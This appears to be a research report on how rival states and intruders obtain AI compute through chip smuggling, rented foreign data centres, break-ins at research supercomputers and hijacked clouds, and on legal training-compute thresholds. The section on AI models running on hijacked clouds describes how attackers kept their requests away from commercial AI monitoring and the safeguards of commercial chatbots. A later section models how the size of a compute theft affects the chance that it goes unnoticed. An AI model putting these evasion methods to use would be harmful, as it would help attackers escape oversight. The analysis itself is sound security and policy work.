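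Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* summarizes an investigation by The Information, which alleges that a network linked to Megaspeed moved around 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify the allegations. If they are true, the total is probably in the upper half of the range, because this network alone moved more chips than all of Epoch AI's listed cases combined.

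In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre was one it had legally shipped to a Malaysian customer as a sample a year earlier, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte says it had every permit and the buyer's signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, neither the permits nor the promise prevented the diversion.

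### The Malaysian trade records

Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

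The inference from the missing $3.2 billion depends on sellers having more reason than buyers to misreport the servers. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so an importer there has little reason to mislead Chinese customs. A seller in Malaysia has to worry about US investigators, suppliers who have forbidden resale and, since July 2025, a Malaysian permit requirement (Bloomberg, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025). If sellers disguised the servers and buyers declared them honestly, the records would show this kind of gap.

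Malaysian customs has since caught shipments that fit the pattern. In June 2026 officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers that shippers had declared as "computer components" in transit through Malaysia (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*). In October they found 30 more labeled "electronic components" and linked at least five cases to one syndicate (The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*). But officials have not named the destination, and these seizures came after the period the study covers.

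There are several innocent ways to get a gap:

- Malaysia may record a shipment as going to Hong Kong while China records the same goods as coming from Malaysia. CFR, an American think tank, notes that trade through Hong Kong has long distorted comparisons of US and Chinese figures.
- Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export statistics.
- The two customs services may put the same machine in different categories.
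- Imports usually include freight and insurance while exports don't, though this can't explain a sixfold difference.

Gaps in trade data can also come from tariff evasion. The New York Fed attributes part of the discrepancy in US–China trade to under-reported American imports. A customs category for servers also doesn't identify the chips inside, so some of the $3.8 billion may have been ordinary servers, or machines with H20 chips, which Nvidia could sell to China without a special licence until April 2025.

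If all of the missing $3.2 billion consisted of restricted servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100 equivalents at the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case. This is a rough upper estimate. Smuggled servers often sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and if Chinese customs recorded those higher prices, the figure drops to between 90,000 and 120,000. The study is therefore evidence of large-scale smuggling through one country, but its estimate can't be added to the 660,000 because both may count many of the same chips.

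Most of the hardware that enters Malaysia may well stay there. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, over four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Two months of exports at that rate would exceed the two-year gap in the trade records.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies can still train models on chips that stay in Malaysia. Until November 2026, they could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import (A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each, carrying a total of 4.8 petabytes of training data for use on rented servers (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*). They planned to take the finished models home, Fortune (2025) reports. Malaysia investigated and found no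 evidence of illicit trade, which is consistent with the story because renting the servers broke no export rule. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out compute rented abroad, so Chinese developers have access to more than 2 million H100 equivalents, though how much more is unknown.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round restrictions on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the operator starts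 using them to provide such a company with large amounts of compute.

The threshold is 12 million in "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

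The threshold is high compared with any research grant. Running 750 H100s for a year provides 6.6 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the main Apertus run and almost five times the largest British award, so a Chinese company given that award over a year would stay below the threshold. The control also refers to companies, so it is unclear whether it covers universities.

Enforcement depends heavily on data centres identifying their customers' owners, and Malaysia's cooperation is uncertain. Its government has told operators to follow the US rules, but The Rakyat Post reports that it admits it has no specific laws against physical re-export. This admission is hard to reconcile with the 2025 permit requirement and with customs seizures under the Strategic Trade Act.

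### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Estimates for the other three countries are much less reliable. Nobody appears to have published anything comparable to Epoch AI's work on China, and the machines that governments and companies have announced are old. All three countries are under US arms embargoes, so the new rule on remote access covers their companies. Broader sanctions already cut them off from most Western suppliers.

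Russia has the best-documented hardware. In 2021 the technology company Yandex had three machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers, with about 3,800 A100s in total, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. Western governments banned chip exports to Russia in 2022. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, which leads much of the country's AI work, said in 2023 that AI chips were the hardest hardware to replace.

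Resellers offer Russian buyers a way round the ban. In October 2026 a Chinese company, Runli, advertised 80 servers with eight Blackwell chips each, supposedly in Malaysia and ready to ship through Hong Kong (TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026)). The servers would equal about 1,600 H100s, more than all three Yandex machines, and would cost about $80 million at Chinese grey-market prices. WireScreen, the research firm that found the advertisements, could not confirm that any restricted chip had reached Russia. However, trade records do show Runli sending servers and semiconductors to Russian companies, and its customers include a supplier to the Russian military.

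Less is publicly known about Iran's compute. Officials claimed that Simorgh, a university supercomputer they unveiled in 2021, reached 0.56 petaflops. Fewer than ten Nvidia H100 chips could match that if the figure refers to high-precision arithmetic, as such figures usually do. Private companies and the armed forces may have bought far more computing power since then. Iranian developers have said little in detail about what limits them, so the shortage is inferred from sanctions and old machines.

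There is no usable figure for North Korea's compute. Money is probably not its main obstacle to getting more, because the FBI attributes the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025 to North Korean hackers. About $1.5 million, a thousandth of that sum, would rent over 500,000 H100-hours at October's price if a provider accepted North Korea as a customer.

A compute shortage hinders building new models more than it hinders misusing existing ones. One server with eight H100s can run a strong open-weight model, and any of these governments could probably obtain one. A shortage limits how many copies of the model they can run and rules out a competitive training run. A foreign research grant is too small to change that and would help only with smaller jobs.

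### A grant beside a year of smuggling

The table shows how long other sources would take to supply 1 million H100-hours, the most one project could get under UKRI's call for six-month projects. It assumes that the chips run continuously and that one Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s, roughly the ratio in Epoch AI's figures.

| Source | H100 equivalents | H100-hours per year | Time to supply 1 million |
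|---|---|---|---|
| The rack found in Shanghai | 180 | 1.6 million | 33 weeks |
| US threshold for remote access | 750 | 6.6 million | 8 weeks |
| The servers Runli advertised | 1,600 | 14 million | 26 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 48 million | 8 days |
| First phase of HUMAIN's planned cluster | 45,000 | 390 million | 22 hours |
| Chips smuggled to China in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 480,000 | 4.2 billion | 2 hours |

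One smuggled rack supplies slightly more compute in a year than the largest award in the British open access call. The low end of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled in 2025 is 189,000 H100 equivalents. Together, those chips would supply a million GPU hours in about five hours.

Smuggled chips are less useful than they appear in the table, because dealers sell many of them in lots of dozens or hundreds to scattered buyers, who can't combine them for a single training run. A grant on a national machine comes with a fast network and engineers who can keep a large job running. China already has big clusters and such engineers, so this advantage would be more valuable to a country like Iran. If Iran had 1,000 H100 equivalents, a million-hour grant would raise its compute for the year by 11%, compared with about 0.006% for China.

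National totals also don't show shortages in individual laboratories. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, according to the American non-profit C4ADS (2026). If these were H100-class chips, as the price of about $30,000 each suggests, together they could supply 490,000 GPU-hours a year. A large British grant would be a considerable gain for one of these laboratories, though negligible in China's total.

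### Foreign accounts, joint projects and front companies

There appears to be no publicly documented case of any of these four states getting AI compute from another country's public scheme through a legitimate account, a joint project or a front company. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a researcher who uses an approved account for an approved purpose breaks no rule, and operators rarely publish details of what their users do. C4ADS traced chips through procurement, trade and company records, but it was not looking for foreign accounts and was unlikely to find any.

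A personal account is the simplest route. A visiting researcher from China or Iran could join a project in Britain, train a specialized model and take it home on a hard drive. However, Britain vets many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before granting them visas. The researcher would also leave a name and a record of computing jobs, unlike a hacker who hijacks the machine.

In a joint project, a colleague can run the job and send the results to a foreign partner that has no account, so screening the list of users would miss that partner. The United Nations has suspended most scientific cooperation with North Korea since 2016, but nothing similar covers China, and ordinary academic work with Chinese universities is common. If the partners intend to publish the model, the collaboration gives the foreign partner little that it couldn't have downloaded later. Collaborations deserve attention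 when the partners share a specialized model but do not release it.

Front companies are the best-documented method for buying hardware. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade, a computer supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers using false end-user documents. Singapore has charged four people and four companies over false claims about who would use servers. Both sets of charges remain unproven. Front companies could also apply for subsidized compute, but they would get little of it. Collecting 1 million hours would take 50 companies using British Rapid Access awards of 20,000 hours each, or more than 200 using India's automatic approvals of under 5,000 hours. Those hours would be worth $2.7 million at October's price, while a single successful front company buying hardware can obtain thousands of chips.

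North Korea has a more plausible route. US prosecutors have shown that its workers get remote programming jobs at American companies under stolen identities. If a start-up with subsidized compute hired such a worker, the worker could use the start-up's allocation without having to apply for compute. No such case has come to light, and a start-up would probably notice if someone used most of its hours. But checks on the applicant company would not catch an employee with a false identity, so the operator would need to check individual users too.

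### China's own subsidies

China also subsidizes compute for its own developers. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that at least 17 city governments had promised start-ups vouchers for computing time, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. At October's world price, a voucher would buy 51,000 to 102,000 H100-hours, about the same as a small grant elsewhere. Chinese prices may differ, and an announced budget doesn't show how much compute firms received.

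When a country can't get more chips, a voucher mostly affects which company uses the chips it has. The voucher adds to national capability if it moves chips to a more capable developer or brings idle chips into use. Over time, the extra demand can also help domestic chipmakers grow. In the formula, p₁ may rise for the start-up with the voucher and fall for whoever it outbids. In Britain or India, the same subsidy can bring in additional chips from the world market.

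Some users of China's national supercomputing centres may work for the military. In 2021, the United States put seven Chinese supercomputing organizations, including four national centres, on its trade blacklist over alleged military work. These centres add hostile capability from an American point of view, but they are part of China's own programme, so limiting academic grants in Britain or Europe would not affect them.

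### Countries that subsidies turn into developers

India, South Korea and the Gulf states are subsidizing compute to create national developers, and the subsidies are large enough to do so. Whether this increases danger depends on what the new developers can build, what their governments want and who else gets access.

India's programme has so far mainly added commercial competitors. Even Sarvam, the start-up with the largest allocation, has probably used less compute for training than the developers of the leading open-weight models. The Indian state gets a domestic supplier that no foreign government can cut off, which could eventually matter for military use, but little dangerous capability that it couldn't already download. India is also a possible transit route for chips. C4ADS identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and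 China between 2023 and 2025. However, Outlook India notes that the Indian government has not confirmed any smuggling operation comparable to those in Southeast Asia.

South Korea is working on a larger scale. In August 2025 it chose five teams to develop national models with government support, and in October Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for the government. South Korea is a close US ally, so hostile use against Western countries is unlikely. Accidents are a more relevant risk. For example, a company might train a dangerous model and fail to protect its parameters from theft. South Korea has hostile neighbours with skilled hackers, but there is little evidence on whether its developers protect their models better or worse than American developers do.

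The Gulf states come closest to adding a frontier developer. At the efficiency of the Apertus run, the first phase of HUMAIN's planned cluster could deliver about 10^26 FLOP in three months, a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. With frontier methods and data, that would be enough to match a frontier model about seven months old. The full cluster would be several times larger. HUMAIN has not yet shown that it has frontier methods. If it acquires them, the subsidy will have added a developer whose mistakes could matter as much as those of the leading companies, and open-weight models may not already provide the same capability at that scale.

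Operators of Gulf clusters could also relieve a rival state's shortage by renting compute to its companies. A Chinese customer renting a tenth of HUMAIN's first phase would have 4,500 H100 equivalents, or 39 million GPU-hours a year, 28 times the largest British award. The new US rule requires a licence for such a rental, and chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need one too, unless only preapproved organizations are involved (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). A government that wants to keep subsidized compute away from rival states would therefore gain much more by checking such a cluster's commercial tenants than by checking the nationality of academic grantees.

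## Reported break-ins and misuse at research supercomputers

Intruders can use a public supercomputer without winning a research award, and approved users can run something other than their approved project. Both have happened at research supercomputers, but the people involved in publicly reported cases mostly mined cryptocurrency or copied data. No public report describes anyone using a research supercomputer in these ways to build a dangerous AI model. The nearest case is an espionage group that Google suspects of running AI models on hijacked cloud resources in 2026.

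### The European intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020 intruders used stolen logins to break into research supercomputers in several European countries. ARCHER, Britain's national machine at the University of Edinburgh, was running coronavirus research when its operators took it offline, according to *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) by the security company Cado Security. A physicist at Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Centre reported that the attackers had also reached that centre. Centres in Stuttgart, Karlsruhe, Jülich and Dresden also closed machines, and the Swiss centre that later trained Apertus cut off outside access.

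Users of these machines often log in with a digital key, stored in a file, instead of a password. Some users had not protected their keys with a passphrase, so an intruder who found the file could use it immediately. Davenport (2026) writes in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* that the break-ins spread easily because researchers start on a small university machine and move up to larger ones, and the heaviest users collect accounts on as many machines as they can. Administrators also can't check whether a user has protected a key, or even which computer it is on.

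Davenport, a mathematician at the University of Bath, led the response there. Bath's machine, Balena, had 400 users and no security plan of its own. On the evening of 11 May, Balena's manager forwarded a warning about ARCHER under a subject line that didn't convey the urgency. A response team formed the next afternoon, found that one account gave the attackers a way into Balena, and temporarily blocked outgoing connections. The team saw no sign yet that the attackers had administrator control. By the afternoon of 13 May, the team believed the attackers had compromised Balena and took the machine offline. It returned to service on 22 May.

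The warning had travelled slowly, from Jülich to the German branch of Cray, a supercomputer manufacturer, then to Cray's British branch, and then to ARCHER's staff. Spam filters at Bath caught the team's own emails about the incident. The university dated the start of the attack on Balena to 3 May, so the intruders had about eight days before the warning arrived. They used some of that time for preparations, but the team found no evidence to show whether they had taken anything.

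Davenport says that six years later, people without access to classified information still don't know which flaw gave the attackers administrator control. He thinks the flaw was previously unknown, in which case no update would have fixed it. An anonymous British administrator quoted by Cado Security suggested that the attackers used a flaw that was already public. If so, the centres were vulnerable partly because they update slowly. Emptying a supercomputer of running jobs can take a week or more, and Bath did it about once a year.

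### Uncertainty about the motive

The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centres, described two incidents. According to Cado Security's summary, the compromised machines in one incident ran mining software and connected to a server the attackers probably operated. In the other, intruders stole logins, connected through compromised networks in Poland and China, and erased traces of their activity. Logins in both incidents came from the same compromised machine at a university in Krakow.

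News reports soon described the whole campaign as cryptocurrency mining, but Davenport and some of his colleagues thought the mining might be camouflage. The technical evidence gives them some support. A British regional centre found a program for erasing traces whose digital fingerprint matches one on Cado Security's list. Cado Security links that kind of program to EGI's incident with the stolen logins, while the mining software came from EGI's other incident. The attackers also built their programs separately on each victim's machine, whereas mining gangs usually copy the same file to every machine.

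Espionage is possible, since ARCHER was running coronavirus research and the FBI warned that week about attacks on such work. The Chinese addresses are weak evidence of espionage because the attackers had apparently broken into those networks too. Cado Security thought that if EGI was right about the cryptocurrency mining, the motive was more likely profit than espionage. Some of the machines were probably used for mining, but the purpose of the British intrusions remains unknown.

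Whatever the attackers wanted, they could not have got much computing power for AI. ARCHER had about 120,000 processor cores, each capable of roughly 2 × 10^10 operations per second, for a theoretical peak of

120,000 × (2 × 10^10) = 2.4 × 10^15 operations per second.

This is about as much AI compute as two to five H100 chips provide, depending on arithmetic precision. An intruder who took over Isambard-AI today would control more than a thousand times as much.

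Intruders reportedly stole computing time in June 2026 from South Africa's Lengau cluster, another older machine. When it opened in 2016, it ran at about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a single H100. Even complete control of a machine like this would help little with training a large model.

### Approved users who mined cryptocurrency

Some misuse comes from people with legitimate accounts. In 2014 someone with an account on Harvard's Odyssey cluster used it to mine Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency, and the university permanently barred the person from its research computers. The same year, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reported that a researcher had mined Bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. The researcher claimed to have been running tests, but neither university had authorized them.

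The NSF researcher used over $150,000 worth of computing time to produce $8,000 to $10,000 worth of Bitcoin, or at most seven cents for each dollar of public money. Mining at that rate is profitable only for someone who isn't paying for the machine. Having to get approval and use a named account did not deter the researcher, who had fairly little to gain.

In 2018 Russian authorities arrested engineers at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov for trying to mine Bitcoin on its supercomputer. The machine was supposed to stay disconnected from the internet, and the attempt to connect it alerted the laboratory's security staff. Few academic supercomputers could rely on such an alert, because their users routinely log in from outside and download data.

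Cryptocurrency mining is also easier to recognize than AI misuse. Most research projects don't involve it, its software is well known, and miners usually have to exchange results with an outside server. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on hazardous biology data runs the same software as a colleague who fine-tunes one on chemistry. An administrator would have to look at the data or the finished model to tell the two apart.

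Approved users can also cause harm without meaning to, as the Apertus team nearly did when outside internet providers mistook its website checks for an attack. A system that flags unusual activity will also flag honest projects, so staff need to know what a project is doing to interpret an alert.

### AI models on hijacked clouds

The closest known case to stealing public compute for dangerous AI appears in the September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google saw intruders install open-weight models inside cloud systems they had broken into, and it suspects UNC6508, its label for an espionage group linked to China. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that running the models there kept the intruders' requests away from the companies that monitor commercial AI services.

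John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, told NBC that the method also avoids the safeguards that can stop commercial chatbots from helping hackers, according to World Journal's *谷歌：中國把AI放在竊取網路上運作以躲避偵測*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington denied Google's account. Google sells cloud security services, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing such threats, but it also investigates many break-ins that outsiders never see.

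The public accounts don't establish that UNC6508 ran the models on universities' computers, although the group has attacked academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. World Journal says the clouds had no connection to the espionage targets and that Google did not name the victims. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, warns that unauthorized AI work may be easier to overlook in research environments because they already use so much computing power. The warning is sensible for universities, but it isn't evidence that one of them owned the hijacked machines.

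The models answered prompts, so the group used the stolen compute for inference. The press accounts of Google's findings don't mention training, what the group asked the models, or how many chips it used. It may have needed only a single eight-chip server, which China's intelligence services could easily obtain despite the country's chip shortage. The group probably broke into other people's clouds for secrecy, not for computing power it couldn't get otherwise.

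The case therefore differs from the feared one, since the owners of the hijacked machines may have had nothing to do with research and the attackers probably gained secrecy more than capability. But it shows that a capable, hostile group considers it worthwhile to run open-weight models on stolen hardware. A poorer group could use the same method to get compute as well as secrecy.

Google also described a theft in which the attacker was clearly after computing power, at least partly. In April 2026 the attacker found an exposed access token, a code that lets software log in to an account, and used it to start high-performance GPU machines in the cloud at the victim's expense. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that the attacker then looked for more GPU capacity. Morris also reports that underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled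 in 2026, which suggests that demand is growing faster than supply.

Attackers' demand for compute may well keep growing. In the November edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group says attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several AI agents, which use much more compute. In one earlier case, a criminal broke into a company's cloud, then used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions to build such a system, which harvested thousands of logins in under six hours. The attack traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. The hijacked cloud provided a base for the attack, but a commercial chatbot supplied at least some of the AI.

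### Stolen data and stolen models

UNC6508's thefts of data from research institutions are well documented. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* reports that between September 2023 and November 2025 the group stole logins for a web application that researchers use to manage surveys and databases. It then set up automatic forwarding of emails containing any of nearly 150 search terms. The group wanted information on subjects including defence, medicine and AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group specifically targets proprietary AI research.

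The largest claimed theft from a supercomputing centre has much weaker support. In 2026 hackers claimed to have taken 10 petabytes of data from the National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin, China, and the claim remains unverified. Even genuine samples would show only that some data had left the centre, not that the hackers had 10 petabytes. Copying that much over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take

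(8 × 10^16 bits) / (10^10 bits per second) = 8 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 93 days without a break. A faster connection would shorten this, and a large centre may well have one. Still, a transfer of this size would give the staff many chances to notice, so the claim needs strong evidence.

A trained model is much smaller. A biological model the size of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, is 80 gigabytes and would take about a minute to copy over the same connection. Training it requires around 2.2 million GPU-hours, or about two and a half years on 100 hijacked chips. Anyone who wants such a model and can get into the centre that trained it would get it much faster by copying it than by hijacking the chips to train another.

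Companies have already lost models this way. SiliconANGLE describes attackers who stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company, then threatened to publish both unless it paid. The same could happen at a public centre, and access controls that only protect computing time would not prevent it. As with joint projects, the theft matters most when the researchers did not intend to release the model.

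### What 100 stolen chips could do

Suppose an intruder holds 100 H100-class chips for a week before anyone notices. This gives

100 chips × 168 hours = 16,800 GPU-hours,

or about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the efficiency of the Apertus run. At October's average price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the theft is worth $46,000, nearly as much as the entire chip budget of the team with $50,000.

This is more than enough compute for fine-tuning. It would cover 400 runs like the 42-hour example at the start, and the malicious modifications that researchers have timed took far less. It would also process 27 billion to 270 billion tokens with an open-weight model the size of Kimi K2. But Grok 4 took about 30,000 times as much compute to train, so the same 100 chips would need about 570 years to match it. Matching the Apertus training run would take them seven years.

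An intruder could realistically go undiscovered for a week. The intruders at Bath had about eight days, and UNC6508 remained in some research networks for more than a year. However, neither case closely matches the example, because there is no sign that either group kept large numbers of the victims' chips busy. Running 100 chips day and night leaves far more traces than reading email.

### Why small thefts are easier to hide

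A simple model shows how the size of a theft affects the chance of getting away with it. A chip-day is one chip running for a day. If each stolen chip-day carries the same independent chance r of discovery, then

chance of staying unnoticed = (1 − r)^(number of chip-days).

Nobody has measured r, but the table uses one in 1,000 for illustration.

| Theft | GPU-hours | Chip-days | Chance of staying unnoticed |
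|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model, upper figure | 34 | 1.4 | 99.9% |
| One eight-chip server for a week | 1,344 | 56 | 95% |
| 100 chips for a week | 16,800 | 700 | 50% |
| A million reinforcement learning attempts at low efficiency | 77,000 | 3,200 | 4% |
| A run the size of Apertus | 6 million | 250,000 | practically zero |

A different value of r would change all the percentages, but the chance would still fall exponentially with the size of the theft. A second week with the 100 chips would lower the chance from 50% to 25%. Spreading the same work over fewer chips and more days would not change the chance in this model, because the number of chip-days is the same.

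Large thefts are probably even easier to notice in practice than in the model. A hundred chips are less than 2% of Isambard-AI but might be most of a university department's cluster, where other users would soon complain about the queue. On a cloud, the attacker has to request more machines, and each request might exceed a quota or produce an unexpected bill. The attacker in the April case took this risk by looking for more GPU capacity.

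Public machines also count each project's hours. An intruder using a stolen login uses up the owner's allocation. Because 16,800 GPU-hours is more than a whole British Gateway award, the holder of one would run out of hours and ask why. A team with 100,000 hours would lose only 17% and might assume a colleague's experiments had used them. An intruder with administrator control could tamper with the records, as the attackers in 2020 did with other logs, but the chips in use would still be unavailable to everyone else.

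### Public machines and commercial clouds

Public machines may be easier to break into than well-run commercial clouds. Their users hold accounts at many centres, so one stolen key can give access to several machines. Jobs on public machines also tend to run for days, which delays security updates. Davenport says commercial services such as Amazon's handle updates properly. Since the attack, Bath has bought a system with two sets of login computers so that staff can update one while users work on the other.

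Bath also had very few people to deal with an attack in 2020. It assembled its response team on the day of the attack, during a pandemic, with no IT staff on campus. A new national AI machine probably has more security staff and better tools, but its users may still keep unprotected keys on poorly maintained university computers, which the machine's own security can't fix.

Cloud customers configure much of their own security, and a single exposed token can let an attacker start new machines without waiting in a queue. Clouds also have far more spare capacity than public supercomputers, where nearly every stolen hour is taken from someone's project. Public machines are probably easier to break into than clouds but harder to use heavily without anyone noticing.

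Testing this would require the number of break-ins per account or per GPU-hour for both research supercomputers and clouds, and nobody appears to publish these figures. The recent examples of AI-related theft in Google's report involve clouds, but Google can observe much more of what happens on clouds than on university clusters. Clouds also run far more of the world's AI chips, so they would have more thefts even if each chip were equally safe.

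A thief who needs eight chips for a weekend has plenty of targets besides public machines, and could rent the chips for about $1,050 at October's price. Public machines make a bigger difference to an intruder who wants hundreds of chips on a fast network, because few poorly protected clouds have that many, but a theft of that size is also hard to hide.

### Break-ins that never become public

The known cases omit thefts that nobody detected or that victims kept quiet. At the illustrative rate above, about 17 week-long thefts of an eight-chip server would go unnoticed for every one discovered, though the real ratio could be far higher or lower. Mining is probably over-represented among discovered thefts because it is easy to recognize and often runs until someone stops it, while a fine-tuning job might finish before anyone looks.

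Institutions that detect a break-in do not always disclose it. Bath's security manager concluded that the university had no duty to notify the data protection authorities, and the detailed public timeline comes from slides that Davenport presented six years later. The regional British centres kept much of what they knew to themselves during the attack. Davenport says this left universities without a connection to those centres much worse off than Bath. Google also did not name the owners of the clouds involved in the hijacked AI workloads.

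An operator that discovers an intrusion may also be unable to work out what the intruder did. The attackers in 2020 erased traces from several log files, so if someone had copied a model or run a short training job on one of those machines, the operators might never have found out.

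## Public clusters and the legal thresholds for training compute

Laws in the European Union, California and New York place duties on developers whose models exceed a training-compute threshold, measured in total FLOP. For example, whether a developer must report the theft of a model from a supercomputing centre can depend on how much compute was used to train it. No model known to have come from a public supercomputer has crossed the thresholds for the most capable models. Some planned public machines could provide enough compute to cross them within days or weeks, although few teams would ever have a whole machine to themselves.

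### What each threshold triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The version of the law on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still used that threshold in July 2026. The resulting duties apply to the model's provider, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. A provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has those capabilities.

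A lower threshold helps identify general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and they allow exceptions for models both above and below the threshold.

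Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If they can't determine or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The law requires every developer of such a model to publish a short report when it releases the model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large" developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover outside testing and the security of unreleased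 models.

The Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident in itself, while SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

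The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report plans to train models above that threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP. Unlike the other rules, the order also required companies and other organizations to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-class chips.

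The table converts the lines into GPU-hours at 10^18 FLOP each, priced at October's $2.74.

| Threshold in FLOP | Rule | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU indicative line; revoked US line for biological models | 100,000 | $274,000 |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 10 million | $27 million |
| 10^26 | California; New York; revoked US order | 100 million | $274 million |

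The small grant of 100,000 GPU-hours is exactly enough to reach the lowest legal threshold. The 8 million hours for all projects in the British open access call would not reach the middle threshold, even if combined.

### How long a public machine would take

If one training run had every chip on a machine day and night,

days to threshold = threshold in FLOP / (chips × 24 × 10^18).

By this calculation, the Nvidia partition of Alps, which has 10,752 chips, would take 39 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 388 days to reach 10^26. Newer chips are faster, so the table counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

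| Machine | H100 equivalents | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 76 | 765 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 39 | 388 |
| Jupiter, Germany | about 24,000 | 17 | 174 |
| First phase of HUMAIN's planned cluster, Saudi Arabia | 45,000 | 9 | 93 |
| A cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips | 100,000 | 4 | 42 |
| A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips | 250,000 | 1.7 | 17 |

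The fastest times are mostly theoretical, because nobody would assemble 100,000 chips to train for two days, and keeping so many working together at the efficiency of the Apertus run is difficult. A developer with that many chips would more likely train for months. Ninety days on 100,000 Blackwell chips would provide about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training used.

The times could also be shorter than in the table. Training in 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit can roughly double a chip's speed, and the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

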